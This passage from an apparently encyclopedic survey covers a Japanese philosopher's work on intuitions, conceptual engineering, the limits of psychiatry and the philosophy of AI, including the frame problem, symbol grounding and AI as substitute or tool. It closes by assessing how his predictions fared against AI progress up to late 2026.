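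Suzuki limits his conclusion to cases where intuitions conflict or fluctuate, and he does not propose to do without intuitions. He points out that one contrary intuition does not refute a theory, since the person who has it may have misunderstood the case or may have good reason to give it up. He had appealed to a strong intuition in his 2015 book on consciousness. In 2018 he gave talks on whether moral intuitions are reliable and whether they are necessary, which suggests he thought ethics might need them.

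A deeper question is whether intuitions are evidence of one person's concept, a concept that most people share, or the facts themselves. The 2020 book is neutral on this. At a 2014 workshop, however, Suzuki argued that philosophers of mind do better to see themselves as studying natural kinds, the real divisions in nature, than as spelling out everyday ideas about the mind. He accepted that this makes it unclear what philosophers do that psychologists and neuroscientists do not. In his 2022 article 分析哲学における新たな哲学方法論の可能性 (The Possibility of New Philosophical Methods in Analytic Philosophy), he continued to look for a distinctive method, and conceptual engineering is the candidate he has pursued furthest.

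### Engineering the concept of free will

In July 2016, three months after he finished the report on the surveys, Suzuki gave a talk called "Engineering the Concept of Free Will" at the International Congress of Psychology in Yokohama. The title fits his results. If the everyday concept is inconsistent, describing it more accurately will not repair it, and philosophers can ask what concept people should have instead.

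Suppose people use the word "free" both for acts that someone does intentionally and for acts that nothing made inevitable. A conceptual engineer would first ask what the word is for. If a court uses it to decide whom to hold responsible, the engineer might keep the part about intention and drop the part about inevitability, as long as the new concept served that purpose at least as well. A critic can object that this changes the subject, because it doesn't answer whether people are free in the old sense. The engineer can reply that the new concept is a successor to the old one if it plays the same role in deciding whom to blame, but then has to show that people used the old one mainly for that purpose.

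From 2016 to 2019 the psychologist Karasawa led a project, also listed in KAKEN, on the effects of belief in free will. Her team studied how messages denying free will affect people and how the belief relates to moral judgment, sentencing and retaliation, then used conceptual engineering to bring the results together. In 2019 Karasawa and the philosopher Kazuhisa Todayama edited 〈概念工学〉宣言! (A Manifesto for Conceptual Engineering!), which combines philosophy and psychology and includes contributions from Suzuki and Ota.

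Redesigning a concept that courts and families rely on also raises a moral problem. In 2023 Suzuki gave a talk called 概念工学と自律の問題 (Conceptual Engineering and the Problem of Autonomy) at a workshop on the implementation and ethics of conceptual engineering. The worry is presumably that philosophers may change how people think about freedom or blame without their agreement. Such a change is harder to defend if it comes through schoolbooks or official forms, which people absorb without noticing, than if it comes through open argument, which they can reject.

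Suzuki currently has a ¥13 million grant with Izumi, Naoya Fujikawa and Ryo Tanaka for *A Study on Theoretical Basis and Practices of Conceptual Engineering* (KAKEN, 2025). They ask how much of philosophy is really conceptual engineering, how concepts change, which ones need changing, and by what methods. How concepts change may be the hardest question, because a philosopher can publish a better definition of free will but has little control over whether anyone outside philosophy adopts it.

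### Where psychiatry ends

Psychiatrists face a version of the same problem, because they use their concepts to decide who counts as ill. Suzuki's papers on psychiatry start from a related question, whether the field has a common theory. Many psychiatrists accept the biopsychosocial model, on which an illness such as depression has biological, psychological and social causes. A patient may have a family history of depression, a habit of self-blame and a recent divorce. The model is hard to disagree with, but a doctor cannot use it to decide which of these causes to treat first. In 2016 Suzuki wrote about eclecticism and pluralism in the work of Nassir Ghaemi, a psychiatrist who criticizes the model for allowing almost any mixture of treatments. Suzuki discussed the model itself in バイオサイコソーシャルモデルと精神医学の統合 (The Biopsychosocial Model and the Integration of Psychiatry), published in a Japanese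 psychiatric journal in 2019.

He has also co-edited two books in this area, 心の臨床を哲学する (Philosophizing about Clinical Work on the Mind, 2020) and 感情がつくられるものだとしたら世界はどうなるのか (What Becomes of the World If Emotions Are Constructed?, 2025). According to the theory of constructed emotion, the brain interprets bodily sensations using learned concepts, rather than having a ready-made circuit for each emotion. A racing heart may therefore become fear in one setting and excitement in another. If the theory is right, changing people's emotion concepts could change what they feel, so conceptual engineering could affect more than definitions.

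Between 2019 and 2022 Suzuki gave three talks to the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology on the limits of psychiatry. KAKEN lists their topics as separating medical from social problems, turning moral problems into medical ones, and personality disorders. Personality disorders are especially difficult to classify. For example, psychiatrists diagnose antisocial personality disorder largely from a pattern of lying, aggression and disregard for other people, which most people would also call bad behaviour. Treatment seems more fitting than blame if this pattern is an illness, but if it is a moral failing, the diagnosis gives it a medical name without explaining it. Finding a difference in the brain would not show which it is, since every difference in character presumably involves one.

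## How Suzuki came to write on artificial intelligence

Suzuki's main work on artificial intelligence began in October 2018, when he started a project to build a "philosophy of artificial intelligence 2.0". The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government body that funds research, supported the project until March 2022.

Suzuki thought philosophers had stopped arguing about AI too early. During the AI boom of the 1970s and 1980s, they debated with AI researchers whether a computer could ever think, and they found what looked like basic flaws in the programs of the time. Research then stalled, and the debate faded before it was settled. In the 2010s AI advanced quickly again with deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. In his final report, Suzuki writes that public debate then centred on urgent practical problems, such as the law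 on self-driving cars, and on remote ones, such as superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence). Questions in between, such as what stood in the way of general AI and which kinds of AI engineers could build soon, got little attention. Suzuki calls the older debate version 1.0 and wanted to update it.

### Philosophers learning about AI

The project's key question was "Can AI have virtue?", according to JST's English outline, *Constructing Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence 2.0*. Virtue in this sense is the ability to see a situation correctly, feel the right emotion and act on it. For example, a kind person notices that a stranger is in trouble, feels sympathy and helps. Since ancient Greece, philosophers have thought that people learn virtue from examples and habit rather than from explicit rules. Suzuki thought that the builders of general AI were seeking the same practical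 ability.

A related question was how AI might help people become more virtuous. Suzuki himself worked on the philosophy of AI. Koji Tachibana and Ryo Uehara worked on virtue, while Masayoshi Someya, Takashi Shibata, Shigeru Wesugi and Eisuke Nakazawa worked on the extended mind, the idea that people think with their bodies and tools as well as their brains. Tachibana and Uehara concluded that an ability acquired with AI's help counts as a virtue only if the person can explain the reasons for their judgments and adapt to new situations. The ability also has to fit reasonably well with the virtues the person acquired in the ordinary way.

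Most of the members were philosophers and had to learn how current AI works. They could not find AI researchers to teach them, so they read textbooks together. They began in 2019 with Takayuki Okatani's book on deep learning and moved on in 2020 to the latest edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. They also interviewed philosophers who had taken part in the older debate and AI researchers, including Yoichiro Miyake of the game company Square Enix. Many of the researchers thought that general AI still faced a lot of obstacles. Veterans of the 1980s remembered regular study groups for young researchers in AI, philosophy and psychology. These groups disappeared as AI became a specialized field.

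Suzuki openly acknowledges the project's shortcomings in the final report. The members failed to find a good way to classify AI methods, and they left most of the planned concept maps and keyword guides unfinished. They did too little work on how virtue relates to the other concepts in the debate. The pandemic prevented a field study of AI in medicine, and the members hardly worked with young AI researchers.

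In their August 2022 evaluation, JST's reviewers rated the project's results as real but limited. The project had failed to hire the postdoctoral researcher it had planned for, and its members had spent much of their time learning the basics. The reviewers praised the careful sorting of old problems and the renewed interest in AI among Japanese philosophers, but they did not think the project had discovered any new problems. The panel was probably not hostile, since two of its members, the philosopher Yukihiro Nobuhara and the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, had helped the project.

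### Meaning and relevance

Suzuki reduces the older debate to two problems, how a machine could understand meaning and how it could tell what is relevant.

The best-known argument about meaning is John Searle's Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese messages with other Chinese symbols. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concludes that a computer following rules would understand nothing either. Suzuki thinks this argument focuses on the wrong issue. Searle assumes that rules for arranging symbols could produce natural conversation, and he claims that understanding requires the biology of the brain, a claim many philosophers reject.

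Suzuki prefers the version by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, known as the symbol grounding problem. Harnad asks how words could mean anything to a computer that has only definitions. Such a computer connects "apple" to "fruit" and "fruit" to further words, but it never connects any of them to an actual apple, which people can pick up and eat.

Deep learning complicates the problem. When engineers train a network to recognize images, its deeper layers come to represent abstract features such as "dog" or "cat" without being given definitions. Translation systems also work well with internal representations that do not correspond to single words. Suzuki draws two possible conclusions from the translation systems but does not choose between them. Perhaps a system can understand meaning without grounding, or perhaps translation, and even language understanding in general, depends less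 on word meanings than people assume.

Philosophers have mostly discussed relevance as the frame problem, the problem of how a system can take account of what matters in a situation and ignore the rest. Suzuki's example is a self-driving car at a green light, which should go but should stop if an ambulance is coming from the right. A programmer can add a rule for ambulances, but there might also be a child chasing a ball or a police officer waving the traffic through. The list of exceptions is endless, and the car also has to avoid wasting time on countless irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ambulance driver's hair.

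Suzuki connects this with philosophers' claim that virtue, beauty and rationality are uncodifiable, meaning that no set of explicit rules can capture them. For example, a critic could not judge paintings by giving each feature a fixed number of points and adding them up, because the same bright red might improve a painting of a festival and spoil a painting of a funeral.

This framing also suggests how a machine might solve the problem. A formula can account for the red if it includes a term that depends on colour and subject together, and a deep network can approximate formulas with a great many such terms. Suzuki also suggests a method that doesn't need a general formula. A program could place paintings in a space whose dimensions include subject, composition and colour, and judge a new painting by the beauty of its nearest neighbours. In both cases the machine learns from examples, much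 as people are thought to learn virtue.

He has two reservations. A rational decision may have to be logical, economically sensible and morally right all at once, so a method that works for paintings may not work for decisions in general. People also revise their standards when they meet new works and new cases, so a network trained on old judgments could match them perfectly and still have no useful basis for judging when taste changes.

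In his preface to a 2023 book, Suzuki points out that even a network with a single middle layer can approximate any function if the layer is large enough. This does not mean that a network will learn the right function from a limited number of examples. Deep networks often do, but he notes that older theory predicted they would do badly on new cases because they are so complex, and that researchers did not yet fully understand why they succeed.

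The link between the frame problem and uncodifiability seems to be the report's most original idea, and the reviewers, who found nothing new in the report, may have undervalued it. But Suzuki had not developed it very far. He had taught a graduate seminar on the uncodifiability of rationality in autumn 2019 and planned a workshop talk on virtue for the project's last month.

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, thought that people avoid the frame problem because they have bodies and pick up common sense by acting in the world. Suzuki takes this seriously but complains that philosophers have never explained how having a body solves the problem. He leaves open whether a body is necessary.

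He was similarly cautious about deep learning. In *The Philosophical Significance of Deep Learning*, Suzuki (2021) concludes that deep learning's success has several implications for philosophy, none of them conclusive. It seems to support connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a network of simple units rather than by manipulating symbols, but several features of human thought remain unexplained. In his annual report for fiscal 2020, he wrote that general intelligence would probably also require combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

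### Substitutes and tools

Suzuki distinguishes between AI as a substitute for people and AI as a tool. A full substitute could do everything a person's intelligence does, and building one has been the ultimate goal of AI research from the start. A partial substitute takes over one job, such as driving a car or reading medical scans. A tool extends what people can do, as a telescope extends what they can see. For example, a supermarket manager who used to set prices from experience can now use AI to analyse the sales data from every branch.

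In 2022 Suzuki saw no clear route to a full substitute. Animal intelligence evolved from simple creatures that could already look after themselves into more complex forms. AI researchers were instead building systems that beat people at single tasks, and it was not obvious that extending or combining these would lead to general intelligence. He also thought that, with limited computing power, a general AI might be no better than a person at any given task. A specialized system nearly perfect at one task would be more useful, so he recommended partial substitutes and tools as near-term goals.

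Partial substitutes do not have to work the way people do, and may perform better if they don't, but they can also make mistakes that no person would make. For instance, engineers have found that a tiny change to a picture, which people hardly notice, can make a network misidentify it completely. Suzuki doubts that explanations will fully solve this. If the machine works very differently from a person, an explanation that is easier to follow may be a less accurate account of what the machine did.

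In his example of a good division of labour, AI reads the scan and the doctor chooses the treatment in light of the patient's wishes. He argues that if the AI chose the treatment, it would run into the frame problem, because almost anything in a patient's life might matter. A patient who plays the violin, for example, might refuse the most effective drug because it causes trembling.

The report also lists scan reading as an example of a partial substitute, so his categories overlap. The same program replaces the radiologist who used to read the scan and is a tool for the doctor who treats the patient. It therefore seems better to treat "substitute" and "tool" as ways of using AI than as types of system.

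Suzuki discusses software that lays out a person's options and their likely consequences. It might help people decide well, but it could also steer them or overwhelm them with information. He concludes that engineers need to know what kind of life people want before deciding what to build. This led him into the philosophy of well-being, which was not in the original plan, and into a related project on technology that links brains with AI.

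### The books of 2018 to 2025

Suzuki had asked the same question about technology before the project began. In May 2018 he published 100年後の世界 (The World in 100 Years), a popular book on technology in science fiction films. In *100 Nen Go No Sekai* (2018), a short English summary, he writes that people may need to prepare for some changes before they happen, and that thinking about future technology also helps them understand their present society and values. He mentions social media, which help people keep up with distant friends but can take time away from the people in front of them. Whether technology makes people happier therefore depends partly on what happiness is. KAKEN lists an expanded edition from 2025, with 286 pages instead of the original 248.

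The JST project led to two books from Keiso Shobo. Suzuki edited the first, 人工知能とどうつきあうか (How Should We Live with AI?), published in July 2023. In the preface, he turns to the questions that lie between immediate ethical disputes, such as biased hiring software, and long-term worries about mass unemployment and superintelligence. He writes that AI research looks like a failure so far if its goal is an artificial agent that could replace a person, but that it has already achieved a lot if the goal is to make useful tools. His chapter compares these two views. In the next chapter, Shibata contrasts artificial intelligence with "IA", or intelligence amplification.

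Suzuki wrote the second book, 人工知能の哲学入門 (Introduction to the Philosophy of AI, February 2024), alone. According to the author note in the National Diet Library's catalogue, he left the University of Tokyo's doctoral course in 2003 with the credits but not the degree.

The book has twelve chapters in four parts. Part I reviews classical AI and its problems. Parts II and III explain current methods, mainly deep learning, and examine how they differ from the older ones and where their limits are. In Part IV, Suzuki returns to those limits and considers what AI can teach us about the human mind. In the preface, he defends the technical chapters by asking whether anyone could do philosophy of physics without learning any physics.

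Suzuki provisionally defines intelligence as the ability to produce behaviour that suits the environment. This definition does not require experience, so a machine could be intelligent without being conscious. It is also broad enough to include a thermostat, which responds suitably to its environment in a small way, so it seems to make intelligence a matter of degree.

The preface opens with four predictions that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made in 1958. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important mathematical theorem, and compose music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. All four were far from coming true in 1968. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that he expected hardly any further important progress. More recently Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the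 University of Tokyo, has argued that deep learning has overcome the greatest difficulty, and that AI that has a body and can handle symbols would explain most of how intelligence works.

Suzuki agrees with neither Dreyfus nor Matsuo. He thinks Simon and Newell were too optimistic but not far wrong, so Dreyfus's forecast has failed. He answers Matsuo most clearly in the summary of his 2024 talk on updating the philosophy of AI, where he argues that deep learning has solved one basic problem of classical AI, that programmers could not write down all the rules and features a difficult task requires. But he thinks it works only on tasks that are not open-ended and have a lot of training data, so it may not lead to human-like intelligence.

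### How the claims look in late 2026

Some of this dated quickly. Early in 2022, Suzuki wrote that AI still struggled to hold everyday conversations naturally enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject. In the 2023 preface, he wrote that all high-performing AI was specialized for particular tasks, a claim that was already doubtful when the book came out. General-purpose models now work as agents that plan, use software and check their own results, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

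Simon and Newell's prediction about mathematics has also come true, at least for proof, 58 years after their deadline. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude is a general model that also chats and writes software, so the result counts against Suzuki's expectation that a general AI would be no better than a person at any given task.

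His account of which tasks are easy for AI has held up better than his examples. In the 2022 report, he suggested that AI does well when someone can define a suitable evaluation function, a formula that scores each attempt. Nobody can write down the goal of a friendly chat, but engineers trained networks to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, which is easy to score, and the networks gained much of the ability to converse as a result. Mathematical proof fits his account even better, because Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step. The condition in his 2024 talk is less useful. Conversation looked as open-ended as any task until a machine could do it, so calling a task open-ended does not tell us much about whether AI will be able to do it.

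The frame problem has changed too. The classical version, about explicit rules, is no longer the main obstacle, because a current model can work out that a car should stop for an ambulance without a written rule. It is still unclear whether a system will respond properly to a rare situation when it matters. This change also weakens Suzuki's argument for leaving the choice of treatment to the doctor. The better reason is that patients have a right to decide about their own lives, which they would keep even if AI knew exactly what was relevant.

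The distinction between substitutes and tools still holds if it describes how people use AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". On that account, the model went from something like a tool to something like a substitute during one project. Suzuki's warning about unfamiliar mistakes still applies, especially in fields like medicine, where no program can check every step of a decision.

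In a footnote to the 2023 preface, Suzuki writes that "autonomous" might be a better word than "general" for the intelligence of animals, most of which cannot do arithmetic or use language. A mouse has a narrow range of abilities but finds its own food and avoids cats. A current AI model has a far wider range but usually works on goals that people give it. The distinction may be even more useful now, because AI has become much more general since 2022, while its autonomy has grown less dramatically. However, agents that work for long periods without supervision are narrowing that gap. Suzuki put off questions about controlling very capable AI in 2023, and these agents make that harder to do.

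He has continued to revise his position. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, 人工知能の哲学の現在地点 (Where the Philosophy of AI Stands Now), he asks what has become of the old questions and whether current AI raises any interesting new ones. The second question is close to the challenge that JST's reviewers gave him in 2022. His project had been unable to find AI researchers to teach its members in 2019, but in 2025 he gave an invited tutorial on the philosophy of AI to Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing and spoke on deep learning and generative AI at a software engineering workshop run by JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association.

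KAKEN lists his 2026 grant on AI in the "Pioneering" category of the Challenging Research programme. The grant's stated aim is to build a theoretical framework for understanding AI, which was also an aim of the JST project.
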